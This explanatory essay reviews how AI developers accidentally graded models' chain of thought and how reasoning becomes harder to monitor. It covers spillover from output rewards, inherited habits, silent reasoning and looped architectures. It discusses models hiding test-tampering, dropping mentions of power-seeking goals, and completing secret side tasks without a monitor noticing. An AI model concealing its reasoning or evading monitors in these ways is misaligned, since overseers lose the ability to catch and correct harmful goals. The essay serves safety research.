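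Laboratories can easily grade reasoning by accident. Reinforcement learning for a commercial model uses many environments, each consisting of tasks and the code that scores attempts at them. Each attempt, or episode, produces a transcript containing the model's reasoning, actions and answer, and the grader receives all of it unless the team responsible for that environment remembers to withhold the reasoning.

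Even when a grader can see the reasoning, the reasoning doesn't necessarily affect the reward. A program that checks the total in a spreadsheet gives the same score whatever the model wrote beforehand, but a language model judging the quality of a response may well lower the score if the reasoning contains an alarming thought. The percentages that companies publish usually measure how often graders could see the reasoning, so they can include episodes in which it didn't change the reward.

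### Three disclosures from Anthropic

The earliest disclosed case at Anthropic involved Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It seems to have happened because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to keep the chain of thought away from its graders, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

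Anthropic had reduced Opus 4's cheating on coding tasks, and its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) describes a test of whether the improvement was real or the model had learned to hide the cheating. Anthropic ran a classifier on the full transcripts, and again on only the reasoning and comments. If the model had merely stopped talking about cheating, the rate flagged from the reasoning and comments should have fallen further than the rate flagged from the full transcripts. The two rates moved together. This is reassuring about obvious cheating, but a classifier that couldn't recognise subtle cheating in the code would have produced the same result.

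By the time of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's stated practice was not to train on the chain of thought, but a technical error later exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning to grading. The error affected less than 0.01% of samples, but these were concentrated near the end of training, and Redwood Research thought they could plausibly have influenced the model's behaviour.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a much larger error. The code that calculated rewards had access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the reasoning also went to preference models, which are graders trained on people's choices between responses. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6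 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research later quoted the 8% figure for all three models, but Anthropic gave it only for Mythos Preview and later estimated a far lower figure for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also disclosed two less direct influences on Mythos Preview's reasoning. Some of the examples Anthropic used for imitation training had passed through filters that could read the chain of thought. Early in training, Mythos Preview also imitated transcripts from previous Claude models, which had learned from earlier ones. Some of the earliest models in that series had been trained under pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos Preview could therefore have learned to do the same without a grader directly rewarding it.

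### Looking for damage in Mythos Preview

Anthropic said in April that it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. Its most worrying evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In transcripts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. On Minimal-LinuxBench, a private test that Anthropic considers closer to its own use of the model, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

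It is hard to know what caused the rise on SHADE-Arena. Mythos Preview was far more capable than Opus 4.6, and a more capable model might be better at concealment however it was trained. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would need to train a second Mythos Preview without the error. Comparing tasks might be cheaper. One reader of Redwood Research's post wondered whether the model's control over its reasoning differs between coding and the three affected kinds of task. Coding wasn't on Anthropic's list of affected tasks, so it could serve as a rough control.

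In a more encouraging test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model did just as well, so the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words and not in a private code. However, the test can't detect omissions, which grading is more likely to cause, because a paraphrase of incomplete reasoning leaves out the same things.

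Anthropic returned to the subject in its August 2026 risk report. As Mowshowitz reads that report, Anthropic now believes that the exposure did substantially damage Mythos Preview's monitorability, as reflected in SHADE-Arena, although it found no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. The company also gave new estimates of how many of the episodes it trained on had exposed reasoning:

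| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7 |

Mythos Preview's figure is below the 8% reported in April, perhaps because the new figure includes only episodes that went into training. Mowshowitz describes all of these figures as lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. According to a summary on Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic's new controls are meant to reduce the share to below 0.1%. That would be a big improvement, but 0.1% is still about ten times the share in the small Opus 4.6 error.

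Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reveal significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think these accidents are the main reason. He suspects that training on the models' outputs has had more effect, along with the examples that first teach them to reason. He also expects grading to weaken a model's tendency to think out loud more than its need to write out hard reasoning. If he is right, grading should do the most damage on decisions that need little reasoning, where monitoring was already weak.

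These errors mattered less for Anthropic than they would for a company that relies heavily on reading its models' reasoning. In its April report, Anthropic calls such monitoring an unreliable way, in general, to detect whether a model is attempting something harmful. The report does rely on a weaker claim, that Mythos Preview can't do sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about a subject without that subject showing up in its text. Redwood Research accepted that preserving the chain of thought hadn't been one of Anthropic's top priorities, and didn't take the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work.

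### What OpenAI's scan found

In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning away from this kind of pressure. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake. It had built an automated system to detect graded reasoning and used it to scan previous training runs. In some of those runs, the language models that scored transcripts had received the chain of thought.

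*OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI used the affected grader on 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability. Its main evidence was that showing a grader the reasoning changed the grades about as often as slightly changing the instructions of a grader that didn't see it. OpenAI showed a draft of its notice to Redwood Research, which published its assessment as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

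OpenAI also checked its monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, the company also reran the training and again found the score unaffected. This rerun is the closest that any of the accidental cases comes to a proper experiment. OpenAI didn't rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI ran controlled experiments to see how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. The experiments covered several properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and none changed substantially with the amounts of training used. All but one of the experiments graded the reasoning in more samples than were graded in training any of the released models.

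Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer judged that news of the grading alone would have raised concern about releasing these models, and that the evidence removed 80% of that extra concern. The evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect, which had been a real possibility. Most of the remaining concern was about effects too small or too rare for these tests to detect.

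### A change too rare to notice

The review gives an example. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions in 0.1% of the affected attempts that it wants power for itself. The grader gives those attempts a worse score and is otherwise uninfluenced by the reasoning. The share of all attempts that the grader penalises for their reasoning is then

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review gives a figure ten times larger, which appears to be a slip.) Over the course of training, the model could learn to stop mentioning its goal without losing the goal itself.

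OpenAI's tests might not reveal this. The graders with and without the reasoning would disagree on one attempt in 1,000, but the reviewer thinks rewording a grader's prompt could plausibly change its verdict 3% of the time, so such a small disagreement could be mistaken for an effect of wording. The monitorability score might not change either, since the rest of the model's reasoning would be as informative as before. A model could still write "I'll change the tests" whenever it was about to cheat, without mentioning its long-term goals.

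A share of 1.5 in 100,000 sounds negligible, but its effect depends on the size of the whole. The reviewer guesses that the full training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. On that guess, the penalised attempts would contain

$$0.000015 \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \times 10^{8}$$

or 150 million tokens. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 15,000 attempts in which the model lost reward for admitting to the same thing. Earlier experiments have changed how models write with far less than a commercial training run, so this could plausibly be enough.

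The reviewer also considers a grader that usually ignores the reasoning but changes 1% of its scores because of it. That would affect up to 1.5 billion tokens under the same assumptions. The reviewer thinks this could be more training than in almost all published research on how quickly grading damages monitorability, and on a more capable model. OpenAI knows how much reinforcement learning it did and could check, but it treats the amount as commercially sensitive. The reviewer calls the amount the most important fact missing from OpenAI's notice.

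The reviewer assumes that weak pressure over many attempts has the same effect as strong pressure over proportionally fewer. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the usual variation in reward, training on a million attempts should change the reasoning about as much as training on 100 attempts in which nothing else affected the reward. This is a reasonable first guess, but it could be too optimistic, because GRPO can magnify small deductions, as it did for "I'll just guess". If OpenAI uses a similar method, weak pressure could change the reasoning more than this estimate suggests.

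OpenAI's controlled experiments help only if the property of the reasoning that matters changes about as slowly as the ones OpenAI tested. A model might stop making a rare admission after a small change to its behavior in a few situations, while sounding more confident might require changes throughout its reasoning. Redwood Research would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rare, worrying statements such as these admissions.

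The reviewer puts the chance that the grading suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similar concerns at perhaps 3%. OpenAI's staff also thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They may have read enough transcripts to know that the model wasn't making such statements as often as once in 1,000 attempts. Even if the grading did suppress them, the chain of thought would probably still reveal the model's attempts to do something harmful. More importantly, developers would lose a warning that the model had bad goals. Later models that learned from its outputs might also pick up the problem.

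How convincing OpenAI's case is depends partly on how far one trusts the company. The reviewer found the case very reasonable if the undisclosed details favour OpenAI, and somewhat weaker if those details are ignored. The reviewer thought the notice was "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects OpenAI of publishing only the convenient results. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing.

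Redwood Research also warned against focusing too much on accidental grading. A model can learn poor habits by imitating earlier models, and rewards on outputs can change the reasoning even when no grader reads it. Either effect could easily matter more than a grader that scored 1.5% of the attempts.

### Changing only the reasoning

The errors should have been fairly easy to find. Redwood Research suggested changing the chain of thought in a finished attempt, leaving everything else the same, and running the grader again. If the reward depends only on the output, it should not change. Suppose a model's answer earns 8 out of 10, and the developer then inserts "I don't care whether this is right" into the reasoning. If the score falls to 5, the grader is probably reading the chain of thought, which it should never have received.

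A grader that is itself a language model may give different scores to an identical transcript, so the developer has to measure that variation first. The variation makes small effects harder to detect than large ones. For example, if the reasoning lowers the score by one point on 1% of attempts, the average shift is 0.01 points. If scores for the same transcript typically vary by about a point, the developer would need roughly 80,000 pairs of scores to distinguish that shift clearly from noise. The result also depends on the inserted text, since replacing one routine calculation with another probably wouldn't change the score from a grader that penalizes only bad intentions.

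A more direct method is to inspect exactly what the grader receives. Redwood Research thought that auditing 100 random samples would probably have caught the 8% error, provided that the person checking them knew to look for exposed reasoning. The arithmetic supports this. The chance that all 100 would miss an error of that size is

$$0.92^{100} \approx 0.0002$$

But the same audit would have only about a 1% chance of catching an error that affects 0.01% of samples, like the small one in Opus 4.6. A developer would need to check about 30,000 random samples for a 95% chance, so the inspection has to be automatic. A program could insert a unique string into the reasoning and search for it in the grader's input, which would reveal the exposure even if the score never changed.

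Redwood Research estimated that one person at Anthropic could have noticed the larger error in a few hours when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks of work. In what it described as wild speculation, Redwood guessed that many groups at the company were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. This guess is at least consistent with the further leaks that Anthropic reported in August.

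Both companies have since changed their procedures. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the August document, reports that Anthropic is starting to hide reasoning by default and build tripwires into its graders. The day after its disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it was improving its real-time detection of graded reasoning, its safeguards, its stress tests and its internal guidance.

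Detecting a mistake during training is much more useful than scanning for it afterwards, because the developer can still undo it. Mowshowitz describes a different error in the training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where Anthropic meant to teach the model to report bad behaviour but accidentally trained it to imitate that behaviour as well. Anthropic found the bug in time and restarted training from before the faulty data. With the exposed reasoning in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the companies had to try to work out how much damage they had done to models already in use.

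## Whether reasoning stays free of pressure when no reward reads it

A model's reasoning can become harder to monitor even if the developer hides every chain of thought from every grader. One cause is spillover, in which rewarding only the final output also changes the chain of thought. A model can also pick up habits from earlier models' text, or become able to do more without writing anything down. In his 2025 talk, Korbak listed four threats to monitoring: direct pressure on the reasoning, indirect effects of training, a drift away from readable English, and a move to reasoning outside the text.

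### The same parameters write the reasoning and the reply

When a developer penalises replies that contain "I'll change the tests", training adjusts the model's parameters to make that sentence less likely in a reply. The model uses the same parameters to generate its reasoning, so the sentence may become less likely there too.

The size of this effect depends on how similarly the model handles the two kinds of text. Take a small update of size $\eta$ that acts only on a reply $y$ with advantage $A$. The probability of the reasoning $c$ then changes by roughly

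$$\Delta \log p(c \mid x) \approx \eta\,A\;\nabla \log p(y \mid x,c)\cdot\nabla \log p(c \mid x)$$

The dot product of the two gradients is positive when they point in similar directions and zero when they are unrelated. If mostly the same parameters make "I'll change the tests" more likely in both the reply and the reasoning, the product is positive, and penalising the sentence in the reply also makes it rarer in the reasoning.

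Models keep their reasoning somewhat separate from their replies. OpenAI's o3 wrote strings like "disclaim disclaim synergy" in its reasoning, which nobody would have accepted in its replies. But nothing in training makes the separation complete, and a model that has learned to be guarded in millions of replies could plausibly become more guarded in its reasoning.

### Reasoning that leads to approved replies

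Spillover can also happen because the model reads its reasoning before it replies. For example, a hypothetical coding model cheats on every attempt by changing the tests. In half of its attempts, it first writes "I'll change the tests" in its reasoning, and its reply then discloses the change 60% of the time. In the other half, its reasoning never mentions the change, and its reply discloses it only 10% of the time. A grader that sees only the reply gives 0 points if the reply discloses the cheating and 1 point otherwise.

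Open reasoning then earns 0.4 on average and silent reasoning earns 0.9. Training favours silent reasoning, even though no grader reads either kind. This doesn't contradict the argument that an answer-only reward ignores the reasoning, because that argument covers only changes to the reasoning that don't alter the probability of any output. Here, open reasoning makes an admission more likely.

The same process is useful when the grader can detect actual cheating. If every program that cheated lost a point, training would favour whatever reasoning led to honest programs. The harm comes from graders that penalise the appearance of bad behaviour because they can't detect the behaviour itself.

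Drori and colleagues (2025) showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that both kinds of spillover can occur in practice. When they trained models with penalties that depended only on the output, the reasoning also came to look safer, which made it less useful to a monitor.

They proposed two remedies. One uses separate models, so that the parameters that write the reasoning never learn directly from writing replies. This deals with the shared parameters, but the reasoning model can still gain by writing text that leads the other model to an approved reply. The other remedy directs each part of the reward to the text it concerns. Let $R(y)$ be the reward for doing the task and $P(y)$ the penalty for an unacceptable output. The update is then roughly

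$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,R(y)\,\nabla \log p(c \mid x) + \big(R(y)-P(y)\big)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x,c)\,\big]$$

Training rewards the reasoning only for success at the task. In the coding example, every attempt passes the tests, so reasoning that mentions the change gets the same reward as reasoning that omits it, and training favors neither. The model still learns to stop admitting the change in its replies, but a monitor can find it in the reasoning. With these remedies, Drori and colleagues got better combinations of monitorability and task performance than with ordinary training.

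Thinking carefully about whether a request is dangerous can prevent a harmful reply, but directing the penalty this way does not reward the model for that thinking. A company that wants its models to reason about safety, as OpenAI does with deliberative alignment, would have to teach that reasoning another way.

It isn't clear how strong spillover is in commercial training. In 2025 OpenAI found no meaningful damage to monitorability from the two large training runs it tracked. The Google safety card that Cheng quotes describes a run in which the reward had access to the model's thoughts. Features of solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% rarer. In a comparable run with the thoughts hidden from the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

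That is decent evidence that hiding the reasoning helps. It is weaker evidence against spillover in general, because if the rewards don't penalise outputs that mention hacking, there is little pressure that could spread to the reasoning. The risk should be greatest in safety training, where graders look for alarming words in replies.

### Habits that pass from one model to the next

Developers routinely train new models on text from old ones, so a habit can outlast whatever caused it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* says that goals and values can pass between models through chains of thought, even when researchers have filtered the text to remove some of those goals. So although developers choose most reasoning traces because they reach right answers, those traces may pass on more than skills.

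Habits of omission are especially hard to filter out. If an older model's reasoning was accidentally graded, the model may have learned never to mention a goal of gaining power. Its reasoning traces would contain nothing for a filter to catch, and a check on the answers would let them through. A new model trained to imitate those traces would start with the same omission. Outcome rewards won't restore the missing statements, because mentioning a goal is rewarded only if it improves the answer.

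A new model can therefore inherit the effects of grading an earlier model's chain of thought, even if the company never grades the new model's own. This may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which imitated earlier Claude models' transcripts. Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's accidental grading mainly as a failure of process, but the effects of such a failure may also persist in later models.

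A developer could avoid some of this by generating imitation data from a model whose reasoning it trusts, or from an early version of the new model. The first option works only if such a model exists and is capable enough to be worth copying. The second loses much of the saving that makes old traces attractive.

### Notes, messages and commands

The rule against grading a model's reasoning is easiest to apply when the model thinks, answers and stops. Pachocki points out that OpenAI's models now work in far more complex settings than o1-preview did, and that their reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the boundary OpenAI is trying to preserve between unsupervised reasoning and supervised output.

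An agent repairing a program might reason privately, run a command, save a note to a file, ask a second agent to check a function, and send the user a report. The developer has good reason to grade the command, which could delete data, and the report, which could be false. The note and the message to the second agent are harder to classify. Saving the note is an action, but the agent uses the note as working memory, much as it uses its chain of thought. The message is an output of the agent that sent it, but it is also an intermediate step in the two agents' shared reasoning.

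Grading an agent's notes rewards it for writing notes that look good. If the developer leaves the notes ungraded, the agent can write things there that nobody has trained it not to act on, though a monitor can still read them. A rule about chains of thought doesn't by itself settle whether to grade the notes, because applying the rule requires agreement on where the chain of thought ends.

Spillover also has more opportunities to occur in long tasks. In a 50-turn task, the agent may resume thinking up to 49 times after reading its own approved messages. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-6 Astra before release, has preliminary evidence that the model's reasoning may become less legible in the later turns of a task. The institute didn't identify a cause, so spillover is only one possible explanation.

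### Working things out without writing

In all these routes, rewards or imitation affect what a model writes. Monitoring can also get worse because the model no longer needs to write as much. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI examined how training and design affect two proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability is what a model can do without a chain of thought, and controllability is how well it can shape its chain of thought when instructed to.

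The study found that no-CoT capability improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

If a model gives the actual tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, notes that perplexity is equivalent to cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability of the actual tokens, which the first phase of training reduces directly.

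Lower perplexity plausibly leads to more silent reasoning because human text often leaves out intermediate steps. A web page may say that a train leaves at 14:35, takes 2 hours and 50 minutes, and arrives at 17:25. The page doesn't show the addition, so a model has to do it inside its layers to predict the arrival time. A base model that predicts such text better has usually learned to do more of these calculations.

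In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with the ability of the finished models built on them to work without chain of thought. Base models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have seen more data, so the correlation doesn't show that better prediction itself improves this ability. The cause hardly matters for monitoring, because developers lower perplexity by making models larger and giving them more data.

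The finding complicates OpenAI's other proposals. Pachocki wants developers to publish perplexity so that they can compare models and set shared safety standards. If perplexity does track silent reasoning, a shared limit on perplexity would also limit how much models could do without writing out their reasoning. But a change of architecture could increase silent reasoning at the same perplexity, and a limit based on perplexity alone would not catch that increase. draganover's post asks every leading laboratory to publish both perplexity and no-CoT ability, as OpenAI has.

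Models' ability to solve problems without a chain of thought can grow quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the AI Security Institute, which tested this ability on competition mathematics problems. The institute estimated each model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for a problem that the model solves half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result, but even half of Astra's figure would be more than four times Sol's.

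### From 1.7% to 60.9%

OpenAI's first measurements of controllability, in March 2026, looked like good news. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to think only in lowercase letters, avoid certain relevant words, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply.

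The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They usually understood the instruction, and often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. Prompts that OpenAI had optimised to increase control worked on the instructions used to develop them but transferred poorly to new ones.

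Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. During one training run on mathematics, the control score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten. The training that made models better at reasoning might therefore also keep their reasoning hard for them to manipulate. OpenAI said it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low, and promised to report the measure in future system cards as an early warning.

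The warning came within six months, when Astra complied with the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. In the same length range, GPT-5.5 Thinking had complied in 1.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%.

To see roughly what these figures imply, assume that each chain is 1,000 tokens long, that slips are independent, and that a single slip breaks the instruction. If the chance of a slip at each token is $q$, the chance of complying is $(1-q)^{1000}$.

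| Model | Chains that complied (%) | Implied tokens per slip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 | about 250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 | about 550 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 | about 2,000 |

On these assumptions, Astra slips about an eighth as often as GPT-5.5 Thinking. It would comply throughout a 500-token chain 78% of the time, but throughout a 10,000-token chain less than 1% of the time. This fits the institute's finding that Astra's control is much weaker over long stretches of reasoning. Shorter reasoning therefore makes control easier, and the institute also found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors.

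The numbers also depend heavily on the test. In the institute's own version, Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. The increase is large in both tests, but neither percentage is a general measure of how well a model could hide something. Writing in lowercase is a different skill from leaving out a plan, and a model may never use an ability it has. OpenAI calls controllability and no-CoT capability imperfect proxies for monitorability.

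### Why reinforcement learning changed sides

Korbak, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, says that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which didn't happen with the company's previous models. The November study reports more generally that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability. OpenAI had found nearly the opposite in March.

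The two results may differ because the models were trained differently. In the March experiment, OLMo-3-7B was trained only on mathematics, whereas a commercial model also practises following detailed instructions, often about the form of its replies. Since the same parameters produce both the replies and the reasoning, practice at controlling replies could also improve control over reasoning. Training on model-generated data could have a similar effect if the traces come from models that were following instructions about their reasoning. METR got a noticeable improvement from 240 examples of that kind.

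Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined reports that reasoning becomes easier to monitor early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without anyone aiming for it. Across several model families and kinds of training task, they found that the improvement was far from universal and depended strongly on the training data, especially on its diversity. So more reinforcement learning won't necessarily push monitorability in one direction.

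### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

Two days before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth. Such a model, also called a looped transformer, passes the same text through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token. A network with 100 layers that runs all of them twice can carry out 200 steps in a row without writing anything, instead of 100. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this is commercially attractive because a developer can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

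Safety researchers were alarmed because nothing in the technique limits the number of loops. With enough loops, a model might do nearly all its reasoning in activations that people can't read, which researchers call neuralese. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that, if the report was true, it might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Some researchers also objected to any step in this direction, because giving up a little monitorability for performance makes it easier to justify giving up more.

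Pachocki responded that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. His figure is reassuring about neuralese, because a model that can take only about twice as many steps as GPT-4 between tokens still has to write out long reasoning. Adding ordinary layers would also have increased the depth, and that would not have been controversial.

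OpenAI's staff attributed the decline in Astra's monitorability mainly to its greater intelligence. Korbak said that neither direct pressure on the reasoning nor changes in architecture had caused the decline, and that controllability had risen along with capability without a chain of thought over several generations of models. OpenAI accepts that recurrent depth has some effect on Astra but thinks the effect is small.

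Critics outside OpenAI doubt that intelligence explains the whole decline. They point out that it was much larger than expected from the earlier trend and that nobody seems to have predicted it. It was also concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions, which looks more like learned caution than a general ability to think silently. Some suspect there is pressure on the reasoning that OpenAI hasn't noticed, which is reasonable now that both OpenAI and Anthropic have graded reasoning by accident. Others suggest that newer models have read a lot of online discussion about companies monitoring chains of thought.

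No single cause fits the evidence neatly. Astra's no-CoT horizon in mathematics is more than eight times Sol's, which would be a surprisingly large gain from a modest increase in depth, so recurrence probably isn't the whole explanation. Capability can't fully explain controllability either. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that even weaker Gemini models tended to have more than OpenAI's. Something in Google's training presumably accounts for that, and OpenAI's training could have changed too.

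OpenAI's November study partly supports the critics, since it found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. It doesn't show how much of Astra's decline came from each cause. The clearest test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without recurrent depth, and to search Astra's training for exposed reasoning as OpenAI did with its earlier models. Outsiders can't do either, and OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off. Constantin notes that Pachocki himself co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

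The critics' explanations give more reason for hope than OpenAI's in one respect, because a developer can remove a loop or fix a leaking grader. If OpenAI is right that monitorability falls simply because models become more intelligent, there is no mistake to correct, and developers would have to give up some capability or find training that makes reasoning more informative, such as Bakker and Anwar's.

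### What the rule against grading can't guarantee

Not grading the reasoning removes one incentive for a model to hide what it is doing. It doesn't give the model a reason to write down what it can work out silently, or undo habits picked up from training on replies or from older models. Leaving the reasoning ungraded may therefore be necessary for monitorability but not sufficient. Some rewards on reasoning appear to improve monitorability, though, so it may not be strictly necessary either.

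The limits of the rule matter most for a safety case like the one Schulz proposed, in which the developer first shows that a model isn't dangerous with its reasoning switched off. The developer has to test this, because no policy on grading can establish it. A result for one model is weak evidence about the next if ability without chain of thought can grow several times over in a single release.
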